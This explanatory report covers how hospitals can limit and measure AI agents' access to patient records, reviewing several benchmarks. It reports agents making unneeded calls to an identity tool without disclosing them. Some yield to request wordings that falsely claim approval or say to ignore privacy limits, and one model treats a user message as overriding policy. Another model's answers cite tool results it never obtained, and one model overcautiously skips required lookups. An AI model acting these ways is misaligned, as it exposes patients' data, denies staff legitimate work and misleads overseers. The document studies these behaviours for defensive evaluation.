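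In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), the organisation that decides how an agent uses personal data must design and document the data flows. For a hospital, this means writing down which records each task uses. Inside Privacy reports that the guide also calls for clear rules on what an agent keeps in memory and for how long. Also in February, the Dutch data protection authority warned about highly autonomous agents with broad system access.

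### Writing the list for a task

The first step is to name the task, preferably by the decision it supports. In the Bell's palsy case, a list of the data needed to "check laboratory results" would exclude the slurred speech and neck pain. If the task were instead "decide whether this patient can safely go home", the list would include the notes and vital signs from the visit, and the agent could have caught the warning signs without opening older records.

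The hospital then lists the record types, fields and time window the task needs. It lists permitted writes separately, because an agent that may read a medicine list does not necessarily need to change it. Someone must also have the authority to widen the list, since no list will fit every patient. The table illustrates these steps for three tasks, and each hospital would have to adjust it to local practice.

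| | Stage chronic kidney disease | Confirm an insurance number | Prepare a discharge summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and fields | Creatinine or filtration rate, urine albumin, age, sex | Name, date of birth, insurer, member number, coverage dates | Notes, procedures, results and medicines from this stay; diagnoses; allergies; medicines before admission; pending tests; follow-up visits |
| Time window | Past two years | Current coverage | This stay, except for diagnoses, allergies and earlier medicines |
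| Not needed | Name, address, insurance, clinical notes | All clinical data | Insurance, notes from unrelated earlier care |
| Permitted writes | None | None; report a mismatch to billing staff | One unsigned draft; no orders |
| Who may widen it | The requesting clinician | A billing supervisor, for administrative data only | The discharging clinician |

Kidney disease is staged from the filtration rate and the amount of albumin in the urine, and it counts as chronic only if the abnormality has lasted at least three months. A list that allowed only the latest result would be too short, so the two-year window makes it likely that the agent will find results far enough apart. The software can limit the search to one patient's record by supplying an internal record key, without showing the model a name or address. Finding out what caused the disease is a different task with a longer list.

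The insurance task needs identifiers but no clinical data. HIPAA's definition of payment includes checking eligibility and coverage, so the treatment exception does not apply. If the agent sends the insurer an electronic eligibility query in HIPAA's standard format, HHS's *Minimum Necessary* exempts the data elements that the format requires. That exemption would not cover a free-text message with the latest clinic note attached.

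The discharge summary is the hardest to limit, because almost anything from the stay might belong in it. The list allows many types of record, but only from a short period. If a note from the stay mentions that the team compared a new heart scan with one from 2023, the agent should be able to request that older report without getting access to all the records from 2023.

A list also has to be precise enough for software to apply. *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) gives an example of a rule that lets a cardiologist read cardiac data between 8:00 and 18:00 and requires the system to log each read and remove identifiers. On 200 simulated requests, the paper's software made the right decision 99.1% of the time. That figure measures how accurately the software applied its rules, which may themselves be bad. The example rule would refuse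 a cardiologist called in at midnight. It also doesn't specify the task, so the cardiologist's agent would get the same data for a dose question as for a referral letter. The paper's formula for the rule limits access by the sensitivity of the data, but its policy file limits access by data type. A hospital would want to catch such a mismatch before putting the rule into use.

### Trying the list on past cases

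A reasonable way to test the list is to take finished cases, have clinicians mark each fact the work depended on, and check whether the list would have covered it. Access logs are a poor substitute for the clinicians' marks because they include records staff opened out of habit and omit records staff should have opened but didn't.

If the list misses nothing in 100 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. A standard statistical rule gives this upper limit, with 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of cases. At Scout's volume of about 220 tasks a day, a 3% miss rate would mean six or seven incomplete answers daily. A thousand cases without a miss would lower the limit to 0.3%. Random sampling also tends to leave out the patients for whom a short list is most dangerous, such as someone with a rare disease or a transplant, so the hospital should add such cases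 deliberately.

No test will bring the risk to zero, so the hospital has to decide how much to accept. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) treats that decision as a matter of governance that belongs in the written risk analysis, where later reviewers can see and reconsider it. The paper proposes limiting every request from a clinical assistant to the minimum necessary records, but it offers design patterns and no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such limits would hide something important.

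### When the need appears only after reading

For some requests, an agent can't list the records it needs in advance. A doctor might ask, "Why has this patient been so tired since the summer?" The cause could be anaemia, an underactive thyroid, a new medicine, depression or a sleeping problem, and the agent can't tell which records matter until it has read some of them.

A staged list is usually better than opening everything at the start. The agent begins with recent diagnoses, current medicines, common blood tests and the last few visit notes. It opens more only when something it has already read gives it a reason to. A low haemoglobin result would justify looking at earlier blood counts and any record of bleeding. A recently started beta-blocker would justify looking up why the doctor prescribed it. A mention of low mood in a visit note would make psychiatric notes relevant, but because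 these are sensitive, the agent would ask the doctor before opening them. The doctor can often answer from memory, in which case nobody needs to open the notes.

The agent should first read records that are easy to retrieve, not very sensitive and likely to narrow the question. In the diabetes example, reading the medicine list first would have shown that the agent had no reason to open the psychiatric notes.

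A hospital could also limit how much an agent reads in one session. Neupane and colleagues score each item of PHI from 1 to 5 for sensitivity, add up the scores and multiply the sum by the number of accesses. In their example, a cardiologist's session ends when the result exceeds 20. That limit is far too low for open-ended work, because five separate reads of the least sensitive items score 25. A higher limit might work, but any limit on volume alone would count five potassium results the same as five unrelated searches. It would be more useful for alerting a reviewer than for ending the session.

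### When another call is worth its cost

Decision theory has a general rule for such choices, based on the value of information. An agent should make a call if the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of the call. To find the improvement, compare two quantities:

value of a call = expected loss from the best action without the result − expected loss if the agent sees the result first and then picks the best action

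The earlier allergy calculation applied this rule to a simple case. A slightly fuller example, also with invented numbers, uses a medicine that the kidneys remove from the body. A patient with impaired kidneys needs half the usual dose. Giving that patient the full dose causes $2,000 of harm on average, and giving half the dose to someone with healthy kidneys causes $200 of harm because the treatment works less well.

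Suppose that 5% of such patients have impaired kidneys and the agent knows nothing else. Recommending the full dose has an expected loss of 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. The half dose has an expected loss of 0.95 × $200 = $190, so the full dose is the better guess. If a result in the chart would show whether the patient's kidneys are impaired, reading it removes the $100 expected loss and costs less than a cent in computing. Even if the hospital counts the loss of privacy as another dollar, the agent should read the result.

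Now suppose it was normal six weeks ago. The remaining question is whether to order a new blood test for $25.

| What the agent knows | Chance of impaired kidneys | Best dose without the call | Expected loss | Next call and its cost | Make the call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | Full | $100 | Read the chart, about $1 | Yes |
| Normal result six weeks ago, patient well | 0.5% | Full | $10 | New blood test, $25 | No |
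| Same result, patient now badly dehydrated | 10% | Half | $180 | New blood test, $25 | Yes |

The same test on the same date is wasteful for one patient and clearly worthwhile for another, so a fixed rule such as "no repeat within three months" would wrongly prevent the dehydrated patient's test. The calculation assumes the result is always accurate, and an imperfect test would be worth less. A result that couldn't change the dose would be worth nothing for this decision.

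The weak point is the price put on privacy, since one dollar for a creatinine value is arbitrary. The rule can still be useful in reverse, to work out how likely a record must be to help before opening it is justified. If missing something in the psychiatric notes would cost $2,000, and the hospital would accept opening them only for an expected benefit of at least $50, then opening them is justified only if they have at least a 2.5% chance of preventing that loss. A clinician may not be able to say whether $50 is the right price, but can probably say whether the chance is closer to one in forty or one in ten thousand.

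### How ACTMED chooses tests

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, built a system called ACTMED that applies a version of this idea to diagnosis. It works in a loop:

1. A language model estimates the probability that the patient has the disease, given what is known so far.
2. For each available test, the model generates a range of plausible results for this patient.
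3. It estimates the probability of disease again under each imagined result.
4. ACTMED calculates how far, on average, each test would shift the probability, and divides this by the test's cost.
5. A clinician reviews the test with the highest score, runs it and adds the real result to the record.

ACTMED measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, a test that would move the estimate to either 28% or 32%, with equal probability, has an expected divergence of about 0.001. A test with a one-in-four chance of raising the estimate to 90%, and otherwise lowering it to 10%, has an expected divergence of about 0.29. ACTMED would strongly favor the second test. It stops when no remaining test is likely to shift the estimate enough,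 and it requires a larger shift when the estimate is already far from 50%.

One hepatitis C case shows how quickly the value of further tests can fall. In ACTMED's first round, the test for the liver enzyme AST scored highest, at 0.316. With that result added, the best remaining test scored 0.028 in the second round and 0.020 in the third.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested ACTMED with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on data from about 1,000 patients, divided among chronic kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes. ACTMED could choose up to three tests per patient. Both models diagnosed kidney disease almost perfectly. For hepatitis and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than choosing tests at random, using the same three tests for everyone, or letting the same model choose tests without the calculation. It was also more accurate than the same model given every test result, which agrees with earlier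 evidence that irrelevant data can make answers worse.

Stopping early saved more tests. With GPT-4o and the strictest of the three reported settings, ACTMED averaged 2.27 tests for hepatitis, 1.69 for diabetes and 1.04 for kidney disease. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged its choices and the resulting risk estimates reasonable in 94.5% of the decisions they reviewed.

The experiments don't test the full value-of-information rule. Every test had the same cost, because realistic costs would have required expert input, so the results provide little evidence on how to weigh accuracy against money, pain or privacy. The divergence measures a change in belief, and a large change doesn't always lead to different treatment. The system handles one yes-or-no diagnosis at a time, can't yet use free-text reports, and depends on a model that can generate realistic results. It also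 needs more model calls than a simpler method, so it could reduce blood tests but send more patient data to an outside provider.

### Fixed lists or case-by-case judgement

People who favour fixed lists care most about checking compliance. An auditor can compare a log with a list and find every read that falls outside it, and two auditors will reach the same result. Lee and colleagues found that a rule based on task type was enough to screen calls when the task was known in advance, and such a rule needs no second model to interpret it. But a fixed list can exclude the part of the chart that contains a crucial note, and neither the doctor nor the auditor would know that the agent had missed it.

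An agent that decides case by case which records it needs can follow an unexpected clue, but its decisions are hard to audit because it can write a plausible reason for opening almost any record. An auditor would have to reconstruct what the agent knew at the time and decide whether a competent clinician would have looked further, and two clinicians might well disagree about that.

ACTMED offers some evidence both for choosing tests for each patient and for using a fixed set. Individual selection worked better in hepatitis and diabetes, while a few standard tests were enough in kidney disease. Without ACTMED's method, the language model picked largely the same tests for every patient, especially in diabetes, so its choices were close to a fixed list that nobody had written down or checked. An auditor can at least examine ACTMED's scores, although the probabilities behind them are a language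 model's estimates.

Under HIPAA, routine disclosures follow a standard protocol, and unusual ones get an individual review against written criteria. The law doesn't require this division for an agent's reads within a hospital, but a similar one could work there. The hospital could use fixed lists for common tasks such as kidney staging and insurance checks, and allow an agent to go beyond a list if it first records what it found, which record it wants and what the answer might change. The agent should record its reason before the read because afterwards it could base its explanation on what the record contained.

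Clinicians may approve these requests as hurriedly as they sign off drafts, so it would be sensible to let the agent widen a search for laboratory results on its own and save human approval for sensitive records. If agents keep requesting the same extra record for the same task, and clinicians keep finding it useful, that record should be added to the list. Because the list can be wrong, the agent should state with each answer which records it searched and what period they covered. For example, a doctor who reads "laboratory results only, past 12 months" can tell that the agent did not search the notes.

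## Measuring how often agents call tools without need

A hospital that has listed what each task needs can compare an agent's log with the list and count the excess. An agent may call a tool for a question it could have answered directly, fetch fifty records to find one, or take four steps where a clinician would take two. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the result depends on which ones the hospital uses.

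### Three measures on one log

The unnecessary-tool-use rate covers only tasks that need no tool. It is the share of those tasks on which the agent calls one anyway.

Retrieval precision is the share of fetched records that were needed for the answer. It is best reported with recall, the share of needed records that the agent fetched, because an agent can have perfect precision if it fetches one relevant record and misses the rest.

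The call ratio divides the number of calls the agent made by the number in an expert's reference solution. A ratio of 2 means the agent made twice as many calls as the expert thought necessary.

This invented log has five requests, which is enough to compute all three.

| Request | Calls made | Calls in reference | Records fetched | Records needed | Needed records fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
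| What does HbA1c measure? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What does "PRN" mean on a prescription? | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the latest potassium? | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the diabetes under control? | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Why did the clinic stop warfarin? | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first two requests need no tool. The agent searched the patient's medicines for one of them, to explain that "PRN" means "as needed", so its unnecessary-tool-use rate is 50%.

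For the other three requests, the agent fetched 61 records and needed six of them, so precision is about 10%. It needed eight records in all, so recall is 75%. Averaging the three requests separately gives a precision of 47%, because the warfarin request scores 100% and the potassium request only 2%. The pooled 10% is the better figure for privacy because it reflects the share of opened records that the agent didn't need. The average weights every request equally, so the 49 unneeded potassium results affect it less.

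The same three requests took six calls, and the reference solutions also have six, so the overall call ratio is 1.0. But the agent made twice as many calls as the reference solution for the diabetes question and a third as many for the warfarin question, and these errors cancelled out in the total. The potassium request also has a ratio of 1.0, although its single search was far too broad. The ratio is therefore useful only for individual tasks, and it can't be computed where the reference solution has no calls.

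Precision also depends on what the expert counts as needed. To report the diagnoses from a patient's first hospital visit, an agent has to read the list of visits to see which came first, so those entries should count as needed even though they don't contain the answer. Searches that correctly find nothing are harder to score. If a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had a positive MRSA culture and the answer is no, the agent had to search, but there was no needed record to fetch.

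### Questions that need no tool

Measuring overuse also requires a way to identify questions that need no tool. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to define tool overuse, counts the questions that the model can answer correctly without one. The model first answers every question without tools, and α is the share it gets right. It is then offered tools, and β is the share of those correctly answered questions on which it calls one anyway. The overuse rate is α × β. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without tools and calls a tool on 52 of those 80, its overuse rate is 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%.

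Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems 50 problems that needed no tool and told them to use tools only when necessary. One of them, XAgent, used its file system 35 times, sometimes just to save a result again. The systems took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone.

This definition fits hospitals poorly. It would count even calls to Keio's useful kidney calculator as overuse whenever GPT-4.1 could have done the calculation correctly without it. For questions about a particular patient, the overuse rate would be close to zero no matter how widely the agent searched, because no model can give a patient's potassium level without looking it up.

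Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, instead uses the type of question to determine whether a tool call was needed. The benchmark has 1,000 single-turn tasks, 200 each from medicine, finance, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 are controls, which come with the same tools but need only common knowledge. On the tasks that require a tool, the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory shows up as wrong. A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority label is used.

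Of the 19 models in the main ranking, 17 called a tool on at most 1.61% of the controls, and twelve of them never did. The other two were Llama-3.1-70B, at 77.73%, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 98.39%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made no unnecessary calls. Openness doesn't explain it either, since most of the 17 models with low rates were also open. A hospital that wants to run an open model on its own machines would have to test the specific model it plans to use.

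Missed calls were much more common. The same 17 models failed to make the required call on 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed one. The two Llama models missed 24% and 21%, even though they called tools on most of the controls. In a run that Soni left out of the ranking, the small model glm-4-9b made no valid calls on these tasks, yet several of its answers cited a tool as their source and gave plausible values. Evaluators should therefore count calls from the tool server's log, never from the agent's own account.

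Soni does not report an unnecessary-use rate for medicine alone. Even if a model made no unnecessary calls on the 50 medical controls, the rule of three, used earlier for task lists, would put the upper limit for its true rate at about 6%. The medical tools are reference sources on drugs, laboratory tests, guidelines and interactions, so a needless call takes time but does not open a patient's chart. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would open a record without need.

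### Why another test found far more

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You et al., 2026) found much higher rates, also outside medicine. In one test, every available tool was irrelevant to the question, so the model should have called none. Leading models called a tool in 19.8% of cases on average, and open models in 37.5%.

They also gave models the GSM8K problems, counting a problem as easy if the model solved it without tools in at least half of eight attempts. Leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one, so their tool use barely depended on need. Individual models varied widely, from 0.09 calls per easy problem for GLM-4.6 to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

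The prompt probably explains part of the gap between the two papers. The finance prompt that Soni prints as a representative example has a section on when not to call a tool. It lists typical wordings, such as "Explain X", and states that calling a tool for a conceptual question "wastes the user's time". Prompts for the other fields follow the same structure. The controls therefore test whether a model follows a clear instruction, and a hospital whose prompt lacks one shouldn't expect the same rates. Rerunning the controls without that section would show how much it affects the rates.

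The tasks differ as well. Soni's controls ask for definitions and explanations that a model can easily give. When only irrelevant tools are offered, the question may still need a tool that isn't available. The clinical equivalent would be asking for a scan report from an agent that can only search laboratory results. The agent should say that it can't access the report, but a model trained to be useful may try the laboratory search anyway. Arithmetic tasks differ again, because using code for a sum is a sensible habit even when the model could manage without it.

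The papers mostly tested different models, but both tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no unnecessary calls on Soni's controls and 0.44 calls per easy maths problem in Zeng and colleagues' tests, so the choice of model can't explain the whole gap. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, overused tools in all three papers.

On the easy problems, access to tools lowered the average accuracy of leading models from 93.2% to 86.4%. Some of this drop may be a selection effect. A problem could be classed as easy partly because models guessed correctly, and a second round of attempts would then score lower with or without tools. Selection is unlikely to explain the largest drop, from 89% to 39% for Llama-3.2-3B.

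Zeng and colleagues trace overuse partly to training. Models often learn to use tools through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, however many calls it took. In their experiments, the number of rounds with tool calls rose by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded efficiency, the number fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without a loss of accuracy on maths. Qian and colleagues had earlier reduced tool use by 24%, and improved performance, with worked examples that explained at each step whether a tool was necessary. These savings may not carry over to patient records, where missing a call can be far more harmful than in a maths problem. But the results do show that overuse comes partly from training, and that a vendor can reduce it by changing how a model is trained.

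### Records the answer didn't need

For patient records, precision and recall are more informative than the number of calls. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 2,931 questions from clinicians, using de-identified records from a US academic hospital. Each patient has about 9,000 FHIR resources, the individual records of the FHIR standard. Together they contain roughly 3 million tokens, too much for the models to read at once. Yet 80% of the questions need two resources or fewer. The rest need about 70 on average, with a maximum of 2,257.

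The questions came with database queries that produce the right answers. Lee and colleagues changed these queries to return every row that an answer draws on, and matched the rows to FHIR resources. They could then compare the resources an agent fetched with the ones it needed. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o4-mini in five agent designs.

| Agent design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
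|---|---|---|---|
| One search, with a query the model writes | 0.46 | 0.43 | 25% |
| One search, returning a whole record type | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
| The same, plus code to analyse the results | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Repeated searches, returning whole record types | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| The same, plus code to analyse the results | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

Repeated searches found more of the needed records but also retrieved more unneeded ones. With the last design, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same precision, 0.33 to 0.34, with recall between 0.67 and 0.81. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and had a 32,000-token limit, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

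Four unrelated models had similar precision, which suggests that the tools largely determined it. In four of the five designs, the search tool returned every record of a given type for the patient. To get one potassium result, a model had to retrieve all of the patient's Observations. A hospital that finds low precision in its logs should check what its tools return before attributing the problem to the model.

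When the model wrote its own queries, it could search more narrowly, but it often missed the relevant records. One question was when a patient's respiratory rate had first fallen below 23 that day. The model searched for the standard international code for respiratory rate, but the hospital had stored the measurements under a local code. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such observation.

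An agent can also open records it doesn't need while missing the ones it does. One agent was asked how often a patient's ostomy output had been recorded since a certain date. It fetched 98 Procedure records, found no match and answered zero. The correct answer was 68, but all those entries were Observations, so the agent had opened none of the records it needed.

The overall precision figures are probably too high. About 24% of the questions have no matching records, and the scoring rule gives an agent a precision of 0 if it fetches anything for such a question. Yet the published breakdown gives every design a precision of 1.0 on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with tools that return whole record types. Without these questions, the precision of the last design would be about 0.15 instead of 0.35. Its precision was 0.024 on questions about Observations, the largest group, meaning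 that roughly one in forty of the records it fetched was needed. It was 0.84 on questions about diagnoses, perhaps because these questions often concern most of a patient's diagnoses.

FHIR-AgentBench also offers some evidence on whether irrelevant records do harm when the agent has fetched them itself, which the earlier distraction experiments left open. Among questions for which the agent had fetched everything it needed, answers were more often correct when it had fetched fewer unneeded records. This is only a correlation, since a patient with a short record will produce fewer unneeded records, and questions about that patient may also be easier to answer.

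### What scores based on the answer miss

Most clinical benchmarks don't count unnecessary tool calls in their scores. In Du, Yu and colleagues' *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), for example, a model assists a physician in 324 four-turn sessions. It can search a FHIR record and question a simulated patient. A language model then checks each response against a list of criteria, such as whether the reported values are right and the interpretation is sound.

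The benchmark, PhysAssistBench, evaluates tool use only through these responses. Du and colleagues reason that a model must have made the right calls if it reports the right values from the record. They also want to credit models that reach a correct answer by a different route from the reference solution. Both arguments are reasonable, and the method catches missing calls. For example, among the turns where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in Chinese but failed in English, 23% involved too few tool calls in English.

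Extra calls do not show up in the answer. The simplest turns need a single search of the record, but the model may make up to 16 calls per turn. An agent that opened fifteen other parts of the chart before reporting the right value would get the same score as one that made only the necessary search, although its call ratio would be 16 instead of 1. Trained annotators have already checked a set of reference calls for every turn, so the data needed for this comparison exist. Publishing the ratio beside the score would reveal the extra calls without penalising a model for taking an unusual but sensible route.

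*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how an agent reaches its answer. In its 750 cases, agents audit hospital records, for instance to decide whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The software logs every call, and clinicians specified which checks a sound investigation must include and which shortcuts it must avoid. Across 16 systems, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when correct answers counted only if the agent had taken no forbidden shortcuts.

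Even so, the scoring favours thoroughness over restraint. Retrieval coverage is the share of required record sources that an agent consulted, and it doesn't fall when the agent also opens sources that weren't required. The benchmark's other measure, citation precision, covers only whether the evidence an agent cites supports its claims. An agent could therefore open the whole chart and still score full marks, as long as the few records it cites support what it says.

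Chatrath and colleagues report the number of tool calls, with medians from 16 to 55 per case, and the cost. They warn against comparing either across agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop around a model. A lower number may reflect different record-keeping. One framework may put many calls in a single turn while another makes one at a time. If an agent calls tools through a program it has written, those calls may not be counted individually in the log. Token figures depend on whether the provider reports which tokens came from the cache.

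Comparisons within one framework are safer. In Codex, OpenAI's agent software, GPT-5.4-mini made a median of 42 calls per case and GPT-5.6-Luna made 18. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 66.4% and 66.8%, and both cost about 20 cents. Luna consulted 87% of the required sources and GPT-5.4-mini consulted 81%, so most of GPT-5.4-mini's additional calls evidently did not reach more required sources. They may have been repeated reads, searches of irrelevant records or useful second looks at relevant ones. Telling these apart would require comparing the calls with the records each case needed.

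### Running the measures on local records

A hospital can get all three measures from one set of test requests if the set includes enough requests of each kind. If the agent makes no unnecessary calls on 300 controls, the true rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. The hospital should run some controls while a patient's chart is open, since that is when an unneeded search would expose patient information. Some of the requests that do need a record search should have no matching record, and the hospital has to decide beforehand how to score those. One option is to leave them out of the precision figure and check separately whether the agent searched only the right record type and period.

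The agent should run each request several times, because the Keio logs show that the same request can lead to different searches. The hospital should keep the prompt, tools and agent software the same when it compares two models, and keep the model the same when it changes a tool.

Low recall is usually the more urgent problem. Among agents with acceptable recall, the hospital can prefer the one with higher precision. It should measure precision separately for each type of record, because in a plain count forty unneeded potassium results look worse than one unneeded psychiatric note. Such a count also gives little weight to a telephone number that the agent reads but never mentions, the kind of silent access that *Accessed, never disclosed* was designed to detect.

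## Testing whether an agent opens identifying data without need

When a doctor asks an agent to stage a patient's kidney disease, the agent can also look up the patient's passport number without changing the answer the doctor sees. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee and colleagues measured how often agents make lookups like this. The study is a preprint and used only simulated patients, but its design is simple enough for a hospital to copy.

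### Planting identifiers and logging the calls

The team generated 100 patient records with Synthea, an open-source patient simulator, and replaced the direct identifiers with canaries, which are invented values in the same format. A telephone number, for example, is replaced with another telephone number. A registry lists every canary and its patient, and software searches each answer for those exact values.

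The agent had three tools. One returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both without identifiers or dates. The third, an identity tool, returned ten identifiers at once, including name, date of birth, address, social security number and passport number.

Five of the nine tasks were clinical: assessing blood-sugar control, staging chronic kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medicines, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. None of these requires knowing who the patient is. The other four asked for an identifier, such as a medical record number or an insurance membership, so the agent had to use the identity tool.

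Every trial had two phases. In the first, the model received the request and chose which tools to call, while the server returned the data and logged the calls. In the second, the model saw only what those calls had returned, could make no more calls, and wrote its answer. A canary in the answer therefore proves that the model called the identity tool. The log is still needed because the model could call the tool and leave the canary out of its answer.

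Lee and colleagues ran every task under four system prompts.

| Policy level | What the system prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Gather everything | An instruction to use every record tool before answering, included as an adversarial extreme |
| No policy | An ordinary prompt for a diagnostic assistant |
| Short instruction | A sentence telling the model to open direct identifiers only if strictly necessary |
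| Full policy | An institutional policy based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, which lists the identity tool as restricted |

Even at the "no policy" level, the identity tool's description included a warning that the tool was restricted and meant for tasks such as contact or insurance checks. A hospital whose tool descriptions lack such a warning might see higher rates of unnecessary access.

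The requests also came in seven wordings. One was plain, and the others claimed senior authority, demanded a particular data format, declared an emergency, told the model to ignore privacy limits, told it to open the full record first, or claimed that someone had already approved every tool call.

Combining five clinical tasks, seven wordings, four policy levels and 100 patients gives 14,000 trials. The identifier tasks, which used only five of the wordings, add 8,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus each ran all 22,000 trials five times, with the non-plain wordings rephrased each time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each ran them once because of cost, bringing the total to 374,000 trials. The main percentages for the first three models come only from the original phrasing.

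### Three rates from one set of trials

All three rates cover only tasks that need no identifiers. The invocation rate is the share of trials in which the model called the identity tool. The silent access rate is the share of trials in which it called the tool and no canary appeared in the answer. Dividing the silent access rate by the invocation rate gives the audit gap, the share of unneeded calls that checking only the answers would miss.

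The counts below are invented, and compare one agent under two policies.

| | Weak policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that need no identifiers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trials with a call to the identity tool | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, trials with no canary in the answer | 90 | 18 |
| Invocation rate | 20% | 2% |
| Silent access rate | 9% | 1.8% |
| Audit gap | 45% | 90% |

The strict policy is clearly better, even though the audit gap has doubled. The gap measures how far a check of the answers can be trusted, not how often the agent opens identifiers.

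Lee and colleagues chose the silent access rate as their main outcome. The invocation rate is a safer main measure for a hospital, because an agent that looked up every patient's name and printed it in every answer would have a silent access rate of zero.

The search for exact values can also miss an identifier that the model has rephrased, such as a date of birth given as "born in the early sixties". The silent access rate is therefore an upper limit, because some answers that look clean may contain a rephrased identifier. The invocation rate is not affected because it comes from the call log.

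### How often the models opened identifiers

The table pools results from the three policy levels other than "gather everything", with 10,500 trials per model. The audit gaps are calculated from the two published rates.

| | Invocation rate | Silent access rate | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% |

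A reviewer who read only the answers would have missed about half of the unneeded lookups. But the rates are a poor guide to how often such lookups would happen in routine clinical use, because six of every seven requests were worded to encourage the model to use the identity tool. The three models called the tool in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with the plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the request falsely claimed prior approval.

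A hospital's own rate of unneeded calls would depend on its mix of requests. Suppose an agent makes an unneeded call on 1% of plain requests and 60% of requests that claim approval. If one request in fifty claims approval, the overall rate is about 2.2%, and those requests account for more than half of the unneeded calls. Someone could also make the claim without bad intentions. For example, a department might save a prompt template stating that all tools are approved for the workflow, which could make unneeded calls more likely on every request sent through it.

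Invocation rates fell under stronger policies, reaching between 1.3% and 6.7% for the three models with the full policy. Rates for the rephrased requests generally declined as well. The plain request led to no silent access under either the short instruction or the full policy.

Under the full policy, the kind of pressure that preceded most of the remaining silent accesses differed between models. A false claim of approval preceded 191 of Qwen's 216 silent accesses and 60 of DeepSeek's 77. It preceded none of GPT-OSS-120b's 39, but 38 of those followed an instruction to disregard privacy limits. A test that used only one of these wordings would have made at least one model look much safer than it was.

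Claude Opus 4.8 never called the identity tool on a clinical task, even when the system prompt instructed it to gather everything. GPT-5.5 called it in 20.9% of trials under that prompt, though this arguably followed the instruction. With no policy, GPT-5.5 called it in 0.51% of trials (about 18 of 3,500), and it never did under the two stricter policy levels.

However, Opus's restraint also led it to skip necessary calls. Under the short instruction, it failed to make 15.4% of the calls that the identifier tasks required, or roughly 308 of 2,000. A receptionist who asked Opus for a patient's insurance number would sometimes not have received it. Opus would have had a perfect score if the test had included only the clinical tasks.

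The models' written reasoning hints at why they made unneeded calls. In many traces, they cited the user's instructions or a wish to collect everything before answering. In one published example, Qwen noted that the policy restricted the tool, then treated the user's message as overriding it. The models acknowledged that the data were protected and went ahead anyway in 8% to 30% of traces, depending on the model. These figures are weak evidence because two models that classified a sample of the traces agreed on this category only 54% of the time, and because a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice.

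### Whether the extra access improved the answers

The clinical answers scored almost the same on average whether or not the agent had called the identity tool, so answer quality gives little reason to open identifiers. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1 to 4 without being told which trials had included a call. Average scores were 0.002 to 0.137 points higher without the identifiers, and the statistical intervals allow for a benefit from opening them of at most 0.15 points. This is roughly what one would expect, since identifiers such as passport numbers don't help with clinical tasks such as staging kidney disease.

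In one exception, DeepSeek's answers to requests claiming prior approval scored 0.86 points higher when it had called the identity tool. A quarter of its answers without that call contained only tool-call code and no clinical content. Excluding them reduced the difference to 0.71, so they explain only a little of it. DeepSeek may also have skipped the clinical tools when it skipped the identity tool, which would leave it with nothing to base an answer on.

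The comparison does not rule out a small benefit from the call. Trials were not randomly assigned to include it, and when a second model regraded 300 answers, its agreement with the first grader was only fair.

### How far the results carry over to a hospital

The narrow 95% interval for DeepSeek's invocation rate, 23.9% to 24.8%, reflects only differences between patients. The trials use the same five clinical questions for every patient, and replacing one question could move the rate by far more than half a point.

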